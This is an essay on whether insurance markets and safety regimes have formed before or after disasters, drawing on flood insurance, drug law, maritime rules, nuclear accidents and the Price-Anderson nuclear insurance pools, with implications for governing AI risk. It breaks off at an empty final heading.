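# Whether insurance markets and safety regimes have formed before disasters or only after them

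## The question and how to test it

Insurance markets and safety regimes are two of the main ways societies deal with the dangers of new technology. An insurance market, or risk market, consists of the buyers and sellers of cover against a given kind of loss, such as fire, together with the contracts and firms that make the trade possible. A safety regime is a set of rules, inspections, standards or treaties for preventing a given kind of harm, with someone to apply them. The inspection of steam boilers is an example. Many such institutions began around the time of a famous disaster, but it is less clear than people often assume that the disaster had to come first.

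Whether insurance and safety rules come before or after disasters matters because a society can learn from a disaster only if it survives. After a factory burns down, other factory owners can buy insurance and the city can rewrite its building code. Some harms may not leave that chance, including the AI catastrophes that some researchers fear. The history of how other technologies acquired insurers and inspectors is therefore relevant to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists a historical study of past warnings and of "what leads to effective change" among its open questions.

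### How insurance works, and what else there is

An insurance customer pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer pays out if a stated loss occurs. In an example from The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, 100,000 people each face a 1 percent risk of losing $100,000. If each pays $1,000, the insurer collects $100 million, enough to cover the 1,000 losses it should expect. The actual number will vary a little, but it will reach 1,100 only one time in 1,000. If n people each run an independent risk p, the number of losses averages np and typically differs from that average by about √(np(1−p)), which here is 31, or 3 percent of the average. With only 100 customers, the average is one loss and the typical deviation is also about one, so the insurer could easily owe two or three times what it had collected.

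All this depends on the losses being independent, and a hurricane or an epidemic strikes many customers at once. In the extreme case, the same 100,000 people face the same 1 percent risk, but either all lose together or none does. Each person's expected loss is still $1,000. The insurer pays nothing 99 times in 100, but the other time it owes $10 billion and has only $100 million, and adding customers does not help. Insurers can respond by forming an insurance pool, a group that jointly covers a risk too large for any one of them, or by asking for a state backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers will cover. Often they instead write an exclusion, a clause that removes the risk from the policy.

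Insurers normally get a figure like the 1 percent from their loss history, the record of past claims that shows how often losses happen and how large they are. A new technology has no such record, and people disagree about whether insurers can price it anyway. This gives risk markets a reason to form late that safety regimes lack, since an inspector needs to know why a boiler might burst but not how often boilers do.

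Insurance also changes behaviour. The owner of a fully insured warehouse has less reason to pay a night watchman. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Insurers try to limit it by leaving customers with part of each loss, charging careless customers more, monitoring them, and refusing claims from those who broke the terms. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, so that insurers reduce harm as a private regulator might. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks this can work especially well for catastrophic accidents, but also cites critics who found insurers underpricing risk to win customers and coaching them in box-checking. The formation of an insurance market therefore doesn't prove that anyone became safer.

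Liability law encourages care through the threat of having to pay for harm after an accident. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard model. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes minimises the same sum, so it chooses that level. A firm whose assets, y, are smaller than h minimises x + p(x)y instead, so it spends too little on care.

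A $50,000 precaution that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 million accident is worth $100,000 to society. It is worth only $10,000 to a firm with $10 million, which can lose no more than its assets, so the firm will skip it. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause, so liability only partly deters it. It also has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover pays to cover $90,000 of losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

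Inspection and licensing apply before any harm occurs, whatever the firm's assets. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that they have a different weakness. The regulator knows less than each firm about that firm's risks, so it sets one standard that is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. Using rules and liability together is usually best. But liability adds nothing to the rules where firms could pay only a small part of the harm or victims seldom sue, and the larger the possible harm, the smaller the part a firm could pay. A treaty can extend rules across borders, but no authority stands above the governments that sign it, so they have to monitor one another.

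### Which event counts as the disaster

Several kinds of event can lead people to found an institution, and much disagreement comes from confusing them. A precipitating loss is a specific harmful event without which the founders would probably not have acted when they did. A loss elsewhere is a harmful event in another country, or involving a related technology, that the founders knew of and acted on. Routine losses are frequent, mostly small losses that build up experience without any one of them being a disaster. A warning shot is an event, harmful or not, that makes a much larger future harm seem real to people who can act.

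Writers on AI often use "warning shot" to mean a smaller disaster before a big one, but *What is a "warning shot"?* notes that some apply it to any AI-caused event that inspires concern. The broader sense is more useful for history, since a near miss that hurts nobody can still lead governments to act.

Whether a safety rule came before or after disaster depends on which events count as disasters. A country may adopt a rule after dozens of small accidents at home and a catastrophe abroad, but before any catastrophe of its own. Writers could accurately call this either foresight or a response to losses.

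Swiss flood law illustrates the difficulty. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) reviews the country's flood rules and major floods from 1848 to 2020. In 1877 Switzerland adopted the Hydraulic Engineering Inspectorate Act, which brought whole river catchments under the same technical standards. Although a flood had struck half the cantons in June 1876, Glaus and colleagues trace the change to an 1868 flood that killed 50 people. After that flood, the federal government pushed for new powers and obtained them in the constitutional revision of 1874. Foresters had connected deforestation with flooding even before 1868. The Act therefore came one year after the 1876 flood, nine years after the 1868 flood, and longer still after the foresters made that connection.

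### Five dates

The way out is to fix the dates before arguing about causes. Each history needs five:

- The first credible warning. It has to be credible to informed people at the time, whatever hindsight adds.
- The first loss of that kind, with one date for home and another for abroad.
- The first proposal for an institution, specific enough for someone to act on.
- The founding, when a law passes, a treaty takes effect or an insurer sells the first policy.
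- The first effective enforcement, when an inspector stops someone, say, or an insurer refuses a careless customer.

The nearest precedent is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), in which specialists on 14 hazards dated the early warnings and described how people responded. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898, and a comparable warning about chlorofluorocarbons, which thin the ozone layer, from 1974.

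Some sequences of events are easy to interpret. If a proposal predates the disaster, the disaster led people to adopt an existing plan. If an institution was founded before any loss at home but after one abroad, its founders were learning from another country's experience. If it was founded early but its rules were enforced only after a loss, it had existed mostly on paper until then.

Nuclear weapons show why a case needs more than one date. H. G. Wells imagined atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, but that hardly counts as a credible warning. The physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and in 1936 he persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret because of the bombs it might lead to. Other scientists mostly took no interest for at least five years. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* includes the patent as a reasonably good example of action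 on an unprecedented danger. The first loss came in 1945. The first American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, followed in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi*, effective treaties emerged only after the near miss of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Krueger (2026), in *Warning Shots*, cites nuclear weapons as a danger whose scale governments grasped before the first detonation. This is consistent with the Center's account, because Krueger dates the recognition of the danger, while the Center dates the treaties. Judging whether foresight worked requires comparing the two dates.

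### Why a list of disasters followed by laws proves little

Anyone can compile a long list of disasters that were each followed by a law, but such a list suffers from what political scientists call selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because the thing to be explained happened in them. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) tests the claim that repressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. Scholars had based this claim on five fast growers, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, that all tightly controlled labour. When Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries for repression, including slow growers, the relationship disappeared. Geddes wrote that looking only at the successes supplies "only half the information needed".

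The Swiss floods show the same problem. Glaus and colleagues found three fundamental shifts in flood policy and credited a flood with a part in each, but ten of the 13 major floods produced no such shift. Looking only at the shifts would therefore make floods seem more likely to change policy than they are. Even the count of three may be too high, because the 2005 flood is credited with a move to integrated risk management that had already brought a national hazards platform in 1997 and new guidelines in 2001.

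Some reforms also follow disasters by coincidence. From 1978 on, Switzerland never went more than nine years without a major flood, so any reform in that period came within a decade after one, whatever its cause. The 1978 flood hit 13 cantons and strengthened the case for mapping risk zones. The Spatial Planning Act of 1979 did not adopt that idea, although its date alone would suggest that it was a response to the flood.

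Studies that begin with the disasters tend to find weak effects. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries between 2007 and 2015, using the countries' own scores for their progress on 22 measures against disaster. More frequent or more severe floods, storms and other hazards were not associated with better scores and, if anything, were associated with slightly worse ones. Because governments graded themselves and eight years is a short time to build an institution, this is evidence against an automatic response to disaster but doesn't rule out a slower one.

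Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, studied votes in the US Congress after five shocks, including the Chernobyl accident and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On average, representatives became less likely to vote for bills tied to the shocks. Galanis et al. (2026) offer a reason to expect such results in climate policy. A disaster can change what the public believes without changing what governments do.

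A fair test has to include disasters that led to no insurance market or safety regime, as well as markets and regimes that formed without a prior disaster. Each letter in this table stands for the number of histories of one kind.

| | An institution formed | No institution formed |
|---|---|---|
| **A disaster came first** | (a) Fits the claim that losses come first, provided the dates rule out a plan already under way | (b) Disasters are not enough |
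| **No disaster came first** | (c) Disasters are not necessary, though a loss elsewhere or routine losses may have done the work | (d) Hard to read: the danger was slight, or nobody saw it, or the harm is still to come |

To learn whether disasters make institutions likelier, one would compare the share of technologies that got institutions after a disaster, a/(a+b), with the share that got them without one, c/(c+d). The familiar list supplies only a. Nobody can count d, which would have to include every technology that had no disaster and got no institution, so the comparison can't be made statistically. But one well-dated history in (c) is enough to refute the claim that a disaster *must* come first, and one in (b) is enough to refute the claim that a disaster always leads to an institution.

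Cases of type (c) are also easy to miss, because a regime that prevents its disaster leaves little for historians to write about, and critics may say that the danger was never real. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) tried to fill a similar gap in the earlier volume by looking for precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but found few. Most cases in both volumes are warnings that nobody acted on in time, and the first volume selected hazards already well known for the harm they did.

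The most common view is that insurance markets and safety regimes form only after losses. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) rejects the slogan for this view, "regulation is written in blood". Others, including Krueger, think foresight can be enough once people in power understand the danger and see that it threatens them too. Another explanation for cases where institutions form early is that the people who build them want the technology accepted and need an insurer or inspector to vouch for it.

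## The view that losses come first

People who think losses come first argue that a warning alone seldom gets anyone to buy cover or pass a rule, even when someone has seen the disaster coming. Few customers want insurance against something that has never happened to anyone they know, and insurers have no figures for setting a price. The industry resists rules that would cost it money, and reformers who have already drafted a bill cannot get it to a vote. After a ship sinks or a medicine kills children, people who had ignored the danger want protection, and the claims and the official inquiry supply the figures insurers lacked. Companies find it harder to oppose a rule in public, some come to want one to win customers back, and the stalled bill passes.

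### Attention and the ready proposal

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the last part of this account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He built on an older "garbage can" model of decisions, in which, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding exist separately and combine unpredictably. Kingdon sorted these into three independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should act on. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years and with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

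Major change becomes possible when the three streams come together in what Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Most windows close before anything passes, because attention moves on. A proposal does better if it has a policy entrepreneur, Kingdon's term for someone who has invested in an idea and is waiting for a problem to attach it to.

In Kingdon's theory, a disaster acts on the problem stream, so it achieves little if nobody has a workable proposal or the politics are hostile. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues point out in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* that Kingdon also listed changes in indicators and spillovers from other fields as influences on that stream. A rising accident rate could therefore get a law passed without any disaster, so the theory supports only a loose version of the view that losses come first.

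Thomas Birkland, who co-wrote that book, had earlier asked what kind of event has this effect. In 1997 he defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, affects a definable place or group, and does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm later. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at almost the same time. The timing matters because an industry usually hears of its own problems first and can prepare a defence. A sudden disaster takes away that head start, and reformers can argue that it would not have happened "if only" someone had acted.

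Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The best case for the view is the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled some ten million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. Birkland found that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the two sides already held firm positions. Kahn found that representatives became, on average, less likely to support bills tied to such shocks. This may not conflict with Birkland's account, because a spill can force a vote on a bill without changing its opponents' minds.

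Petridou and colleagues concede that nobody can know in advance whether an event will be a focusing event. If only events that changed something counted as focusing events, the theory would be true by definition. Birkland's definition avoids this because it identifies "potential" focusing events by their features, regardless of what they led to.

American coal mining shows how strongly companies may resist the safety laws that losses prompt. *The Irony of Reform* (Fishback 2006), a study of state safety laws from 1869 to 1930, found that large coal companies narrowed the laws, weakened their enforcement and pressed for rules that burdened miners more than managers. Pennsylvania's first mine safety law, passed in April 1869, applied to a single county. That September a fire at the Avondale mine, in a neighbouring county, killed 110 people, and by the following March the legislature had passed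 a broader law. In Fishback's figures for other states, those with more union chapters in 1880 tended to regulate their mines earlier (a correlation of −0.55 with the year of adoption), as did those with more miners (−0.49). These are simple correlations among a small number of states, but they suggest that organised workers could also get a law passed without a disaster first.

### Demand after a flood

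The best evidence that losses make people want insurance comes from American floods. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) matched records of every policy sold under the federal National Flood Insurance Program, through which Americans bought flood cover, to floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. The government sets the premiums and does not raise them for a house that has flooded, so any jump in sales after a flood should reflect buyers changing their minds, not a change in price.

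Gallagher estimated

ln(takeup<sub>ct</sub>) = Σ<sub>τ</sub> β<sub>τ</sub>W<sub>cτ</sub> + α<sub>c</sub> + γ<sub>st</sub> + ε<sub>ct</sub>

Here takeup is the number of policies per resident in community c in year t, and W<sub>cτ</sub> equals 1 if a flood struck that community τ years earlier. The term α<sub>c</sub> controls for lasting differences between communities, such as lying beside a river, γ<sub>st</sub> controls for anything that affected the whole state that year, and ε is the error. Each β<sub>τ</sub> gives the approximate proportional change in take-up compared with the year before the flood. The method assumes that, given a community's geography, the year a flood strikes is random.

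Take-up rose 8 percent in the year of a flood and peaked the year after at 9 percent above its level before the flood, so a town with 100 policies would go to 109. It then declined, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from the earlier level. When a second flood hit the same community, take-up rose and declined in the same way.

These buyers were probably not responding to new information, because most communities already had decades of flood records and the government published maps showing which properties lay in the flood plain. Gallagher could not reproduce the pattern by simulating residents who took the full fifty-year record into account. The pattern was consistent with residents who gave extra weight to recent floods, had forgotten older ones, or had moved in since. Costly floods and less costly ones had the same effect on purchases.

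Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance for six years, with an increase about a third as large as in the flooded community. The increase did not depend on how far away the flooded community was or whether the two had similar flood histories. Seeing a loss elsewhere on the local news can evidently lead people to buy insurance.

A later study, *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024), found a somewhat smaller and shorter effect. In places where flood insurance is voluntary, take-up rose 7 percent the year after a declared flood disaster, but the increase disappeared after five years. The paper cites estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance.

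So losses raise demand, but modestly and for a limited time. The number of policies grew from about 2 million in 1980 to 5.5 million in 2007, which Gallagher did not try to explain. Both studies also concern an existing programme that sold policies at fixed prices. Whether a loss can create a new market also depends on sellers.

### What losses do to sellers

American flood insurance doesn't fit the argument that insurers learn from claims until they can set a price. Rivers had always flooded American towns, yet for most of the twentieth century no insurer would cover a home against floods. Insurers said they lacked accurate information about which properties were at risk, so the people in most danger would be the ones to buy, a problem economists call adverse selection. They also doubted that homeowners would pay a price that covered the expected losses. *Fifty Years of U.S. Natural Disaster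 Insurance Policy* (Marcoux and Wagner 2023) adds that natural disasters are rare and strike whole regions at once. Despite the many past losses, nobody surveyed the flood plains in detail until the government paid for it.

Congress authorised a federal flood insurance scheme in 1956, the year after severe floods in the Northeast, but never funded it. After Hurricane Betsy flooded much of New Orleans in 1965, Congress ordered a new study, and it created the national programme in 1968. Few homeowners joined until after Hurricane Agnes in 1972. Most of the hurricane's victims were uninsured, and Congress responded by making flood insurance a condition of many mortgages in flood zones.

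A loss can also drive insurers away. California had required home insurers to offer earthquake cover since the mid-1980s. The Northridge earthquake of January 1994 cost them far more than they had collected for that cover over decades. Because they could not sell a home policy without offering earthquake cover, most of them restricted or stopped the sale of home insurance. The state set up the California Earthquake Authority in 1996 to take over the earthquake risk. Terrorism insurers also withdrew after 2001. In both cases the loss destroyed a private market, and a government then tried to replace it.

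New Zealand's state earthquake scheme began as a fund to insure property against war damage. The government created the fund in 1941 in response to the bombing of British cities, which New Zealanders had read about, although their own country had suffered no war damage. Earthquakes struck the Wairarapa region in 1942 and left many owners unable to rebuild. Parliament responded in 1944 by extending the fund to cover earthquakes.

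### Laws passed after deaths

American drug law is the textbook example of a disaster producing a safety regime. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the number of dead as 71 adults and 34 children. The 1906 law did not require companies to test new drugs for safety. The government could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

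President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, less than a year after the deaths. But Senator Royal Copeland had introduced a replacement for the 1906 law in 1933, four years before the elixir went on sale. FDA's *Part II* describes how journalists and consumer organisations campaigned for reform in those years, and *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*, a history of the Act, covers a five-year struggle between interest groups.

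The deaths seem to have prompted Congress to pass a bill that was already pending, but they also changed its contents. The original bill dealt with matters such as false claims, food standards and factory inspection. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that manufacturers submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, which became the basis of modern drug regulation.

Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and Australia from the late 1950s, caused thousands of severe birth defects. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the agency's power under a 1938 law to keep it off the market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug companies since 1959, mainly about prices, but his bill had stalled. Newspapers reported Kelsey's refusal in July 1962, and the bill became law that October.

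*New Rules for New Drugs* describes how US drug law changed in 1962. Before then a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected, and afterwards it had to wait for approval. Congress also began to require proof that drugs worked, although nobody had doubted that thalidomide was an effective sedative. The thalidomide disaster happened almost entirely abroad, and much of the law it helped to pass addressed a different complaint.

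Scholars often generalise from such cases. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 Act by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, calls it "commonplace" to trace regulatory laws to crises, tragedies or scandals. Its examples include the Bhopal gas leak, but also Ralph Nader's work on car safety and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which helped pass the 1906 law. A novel is not itself a loss, even if real injuries lay behind it, and if any publicity counts as a disaster, the view that losses come first becomes very hard to refute.

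The Titanic is a clearer example of safety rules following a disaster. About 1,500 people died when it sank in April 1912, although it carried more lifeboats than British law required. The law set the number of boats by tonnage but did not increase it for ships above 10,000 tons, and the Titanic was over 46,000. A nearby ship missed its distress calls because the only radio operator had gone to bed. In January 1914, governments meeting in London signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which required lifeboat places for everyone aboard, a constant radio watch on large passenger ships, and an iceberg patrol in the North Atlantic.

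Maritime safety law was much older than the Titanic disaster. Steamboat laws dated from the first half of the nineteenth century, and the Titanic's owners were obeying a lifeboat rule that had not been updated as ships grew larger. The sinking led governments to agree on an international convention, but the First World War kept it from taking effect as planned. They had to negotiate another, which came into force in 1933. The ice patrol, which the Americans had started before the first conference, continued despite the delay.

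| Institution | Earlier proposal or partial version | Loss | Founding | First real force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US safety review of new drugs | Reform bill of 1933, without the review | Elixir deaths, 1937 | June 1938 | From 1938 |
| US approval and proof of efficacy | Kefauver's hearings and bill, 1959–61 | Thalidomide, mostly abroad, to 1961 | October 1962 | From 1962 |
| International ship safety rules | National lifeboat laws | Titanic, April 1912 | January 1914 | 1933 for the treaty, earlier in some countries |
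| US flood insurance | Act of 1956, never funded | Hurricane Betsy, 1965 | 1968 | 1973, when lenders had to require it |
| New Zealand earthquake cover | War damage fund, 1941 | Wairarapa earthquakes, 1942 | 1944 | With the levy on fire policies |
| California Earthquake Authority | Duty on insurers to offer cover, 1980s | Northridge, January 1994 | 1996 | From 1996 |

In every case in the table, people had thought of the institution, or built part of it, before the loss. This agrees with Kingdon and means the disaster explains less than the sequence of loss and law alone would suggest. The table leaves out disasters that led to no new institution.

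### Three nuclear accidents

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led to substantial changes in the United States but no international treaty. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) classes the harm as too small to measure, though about 140,000 people left the area and insurers were soon paying their expenses. The federal regulator rewrote its rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants. AI Impacts notes, however, that American safety rules were already tightening before the accident. Abroad, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, reviewed its voluntary standards and from 1982 sent inspection teams to countries that invited them.

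In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the fallout two days later. By the end of September governments had adopted two conventions. One requires states to notify others of an accident whose radiation might cross a border, and the other sets out how states request and provide help.

The next accident to receive the top rating on the international scale was at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011. Japan shut down its reactors and Germany decided to close its own, but the international response was a non-binding IAEA action plan. Switzerland later proposed a treaty amendment with a stricter rule on reactor design, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration instead.

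People who compare these cases have suggested five conditions for a quick treaty: harm that crosses borders, a clear cause, an institution able to convene governments and draft a text, a ready solution, and politics that favour agreement. Chernobyl met all five. Fallout reached much of Europe, and nobody could dispute where it came from. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, and its new leadership had reason to show openness after the early silence. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, so its experts had drafts to work from.

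Three accidents are too few to show which of the five conditions explains why the responses differed. The IAEA existed during all three, and the source of the radiation was never in doubt, so neither condition can explain the difference, although the agency probably explains the speed of the response in 1986. Cross-border harm fits better, since Three Mile Island and Fukushima spread far less contamination to neighbouring countries than Chernobyl did. But the notification treaty was already in force by 2011, so there was less of an obvious gap to fill.

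The pandemic of 2020 suggests that harm across borders is not enough to produce a strong safety regime. Covid-19 killed millions of people, with deaths in nearly every country, and the World Health Organization could convene governments. They agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted one in 2025, without the United States. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and it left the sharing of dangerous pathogens to be settled later. The origin of the virus was disputed, unlike that of the Chernobyl fallout, and the leading powers were quarrelling about it.

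The Chernobyl treaties were also modest. Both deal with what happens after an accident, and neither sets rules for running a reactor safely. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. Within five months of the accident, governments adopted only the measures that required least of them and that officials had already drafted. The ozone treaties of 1985 and 1987 also drew on years of preparation.

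### What would count against the view

If this view is right, reform bills should stall before a loss and advance after it, as the oil spill bill did after fourteen years. Demand for insurance, and perhaps willingness to pay for inspectors, should fade as people forget the losses. Technologies with early disasters should acquire insurers and inspectors sooner than those without. Losses abroad should have some effect, but usually less than losses at home. The thalidomide law fits that last prediction poorly, since Congress acted on deaths and injuries that had mostly happened elsewhere.

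Most of this view would survive a few exceptions. But one counterexample would disprove the stronger claim that a loss *has* to come first. It would be a technology for which insurers sold real cover, or officials had the power to stop dangerous work, before any serious loss at home or abroad. Defenders could still argue that routine losses prompted the market or safety regime. But some accident came before almost every market or regime, so they would need to show that its founders acted on that accident.

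## The view that foresight can be enough: nuclear insurance before a power reactor accident

People who think foresight can be enough accept that many institutions followed disasters, but they argue that there are other ways to learn about a danger. Physicists can calculate how much radioactive material a reactor holds, engineers can deliberately melt a small one, and a company with a lot to lose may act on what they find. On this view, an institution can form early if people in power believe in the danger, expect to suffer from it themselves, and cannot go ahead with their plans without protection.

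The best example of foresight in insurance is American nuclear power. In 1956 American insurers organised themselves to offer reactors about four times as much cover as they had ever offered another industry. In September 1957 Congress added a federal guarantee through the Price-Anderson Act. Both steps came before any large privately owned power reactor had started up in the United States.

### Why one insurer could not cover a reactor

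Until 1954 the federal government owned every American reactor and bore its own losses. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, raised the insurance problem at the hearings on the bill. *Controlling the Atom*, an official history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1985), quotes him as warning that damage might exceed "the corporate assets of any given contractor or insurance company". He wanted companies to buy whatever insurance they could and the government to provide the rest.

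Utilities soon began asking insurers for $50 million or $100 million policies. Butler (1959), in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, recalled that a $5 million policy was then "a big deal" and that all the world's liability insurers together would probably have covered $20 million or less for any one risk.

Insurers limit how much they risk on a single event so that one loss cannot ruin them. There were also too few reactors to spread the losses across, since by mid-1957 private companies were building or planning only ten. A reactor accident could bring the same insurer many claims at once, because the company that insured the plant might also have insured the houses, factories and cars downwind.

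Insurers also lacked information, much of which was secret. By March 1955 the AEC had given ten insurance executives security clearances and let them study its records, visit its sites and question its officials. In June they reported that insurers could treat ordinary damage to a reactor much like damage to boilers and machinery. They worried most about harm to people and property outside the plant. Although insurers had not yet paid a claim, the executives said that nuclear power would be insurable only if the AEC kept its committee of outside reactor experts and made strict safety standards a condition of every licence.

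Some in the industry did not think insurance was urgent. Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, told Congress in 1955 that it would build its reactor even without insurance. By March 1956 its president was saying that the company still planned to build the reactor but would not fuel it until it had insurance. Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman from California, said that companies that had campaigned for private nuclear power were now "putting their big toe in the water" and asking for a government incentive.

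### How the pools shared the risk

The insurers responded by forming three pools. They wrote to companies across the country and asked each one that joined to risk at least $25,000 on every reactor. *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* (McClure, 1968) gives the pools' original size.

| Pool | Members | Liability cover per site | Property cover per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Energy Liability Insurance Association | 138 | $46.5 million | none |
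| Nuclear Energy Property Insurance Association | 189 | none | $50 million |
| Mutual Atomic Energy Reinsurance Pool | 105 | $13.5 million | $10 million |
| Total | | $60 million | $60 million |

Liability cover paid other people for harm caused by the plant, and property cover paid the owner for damage to it. One accident could lead to claims on both and cost the pools $120 million.

Earlier American pools had lost money because members used them only for the risks they did not want to keep. The nuclear pools prevented this by requiring members to provide all their reactor cover in the United States through the pools. The two pools that sold liability cover also reinsured each other, so the larger bore 77.5 percent of every liability loss and the smaller 22.5 percent, whichever had sold the policy. These percentages were the same as their shares of the $60 million.

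Insurers then wrote nuclear exclusions into most of their other policies, including those on homes and cars, so no company would pay for the same accident both through the pool and through its ordinary business. Foreign reinsurers had the same worry and backed the pools once the exclusions protected them. By 1968 they supplied about a third of the money, so, as McClure noted, contamination in Iowa might cost an insurer in Australia a very small sum.

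The pools had no loss history for reactors, so underwriters judged each plant by its type, size, use, location and containment. They set a price for the first $1 million of cover and charged less for each further million, until each million above $40 million cost 2.5 percent as much as the first. The premium for Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant, near Chicago, would be $250,000 a year. If that bought the full $60 million of cover, it would have paid for one total loss every 240 years. The pools promised to return much of the money after ten years if there were no large losses, which suggests they had little trust in their own prices.

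Butler dates the founding of the liability pools to the spring of 1956 and their first policy to March 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) says in its report to Congress for the first half of 1957 that the pools formed in January 1957, which is probably closer to when they were ready for business. Both founding dates precede the Price-Anderson Act.

### The federal guarantee and the cap

The insurers considered the government responsible for losses above $60 million. They did not object to a federal guarantee on top of their policies, but they opposed a rival plan for the government to reinsure them. The AEC's staff wanted an unlimited guarantee because nobody could say how large a loss might be and any ceiling might leave victims undercompensated.

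Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance agent who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, doubted that Congress would sign what he called a blank check. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between nothing and $1 billion. Mazuzan and Walker found that Ramey chose the number for political reasons and had no hard evidence of what a realistic figure would be.

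The insurance bill stalled in July 1956 because of a dispute over government-built reactors. Republicans and coal-state Democrats in the House defeated a plan for the reactors by 203 votes to 191, and the Democratic leaders then declined to call up the insurance bill. The following March, McCune told Congress that General Electric would stop work on Dresden if the bill failed again. Congress passed it that summer, and it became law on 2 September 1957. Kingdon might have called this a window of opportunity, though it came from a construction schedule rather than a disaster.

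The Act required a reactor owner to show that it could pay claims, normally by buying insurance. Owners of large power reactors had to buy all the private liability insurance available. The AEC then had to guarantee up to $500 million more. Nobody was legally liable for damages above that total, which was $560 million for a large reactor. This limit protected the operator, designer and suppliers, and even the owner of an aircraft that crashed into the plant.

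If an accident at Dresden caused $40 million of damage to the neighbours, the pools would pay all of it. If the damage came to $300 million, the pools would pay $60 million and the government $240 million. If it came to $2 billion, the pools would pay $60 million and the government $500 million, and a court would divide the money among the victims at 28 cents on the dollar. Victims would get more only if Congress later voted for it.

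Anderson attached safety provisions to the same Act. They wrote the AEC's committee of reactor experts permanently into law, made its reports public, and required a public hearing on each reactor. The AEC opposed these provisions but accepted them to get the guarantee.

In 1975 Congress began to shift the federal share of the cost to the industry. It introduced retrospective premiums, charges that every owner of a large reactor must pay if an accident at anyone's reactor costs more than the private insurance. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, describe how this ended the federal guarantee for large reactors. The charge was at first $5 million per reactor and private cover had grown to $160 million, so the industry could replace the whole $560 million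 once N reactors satisfied

160 + 5N = 560

The solution is N = 80, and the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor in November 1982.

The industry now carries far more cover. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site has $500 million of private liability insurance, which costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year. If an accident cost more than $500 million, the industry would owe up to about $158 million for each reactor in the scheme, plus a 5 percent surcharge if a court found that even this might not be enough. With 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16.3 billion. The arrangement runs until the end of 2065, and some writers on AI have proposed copying it.

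### What the worst accident might have cost

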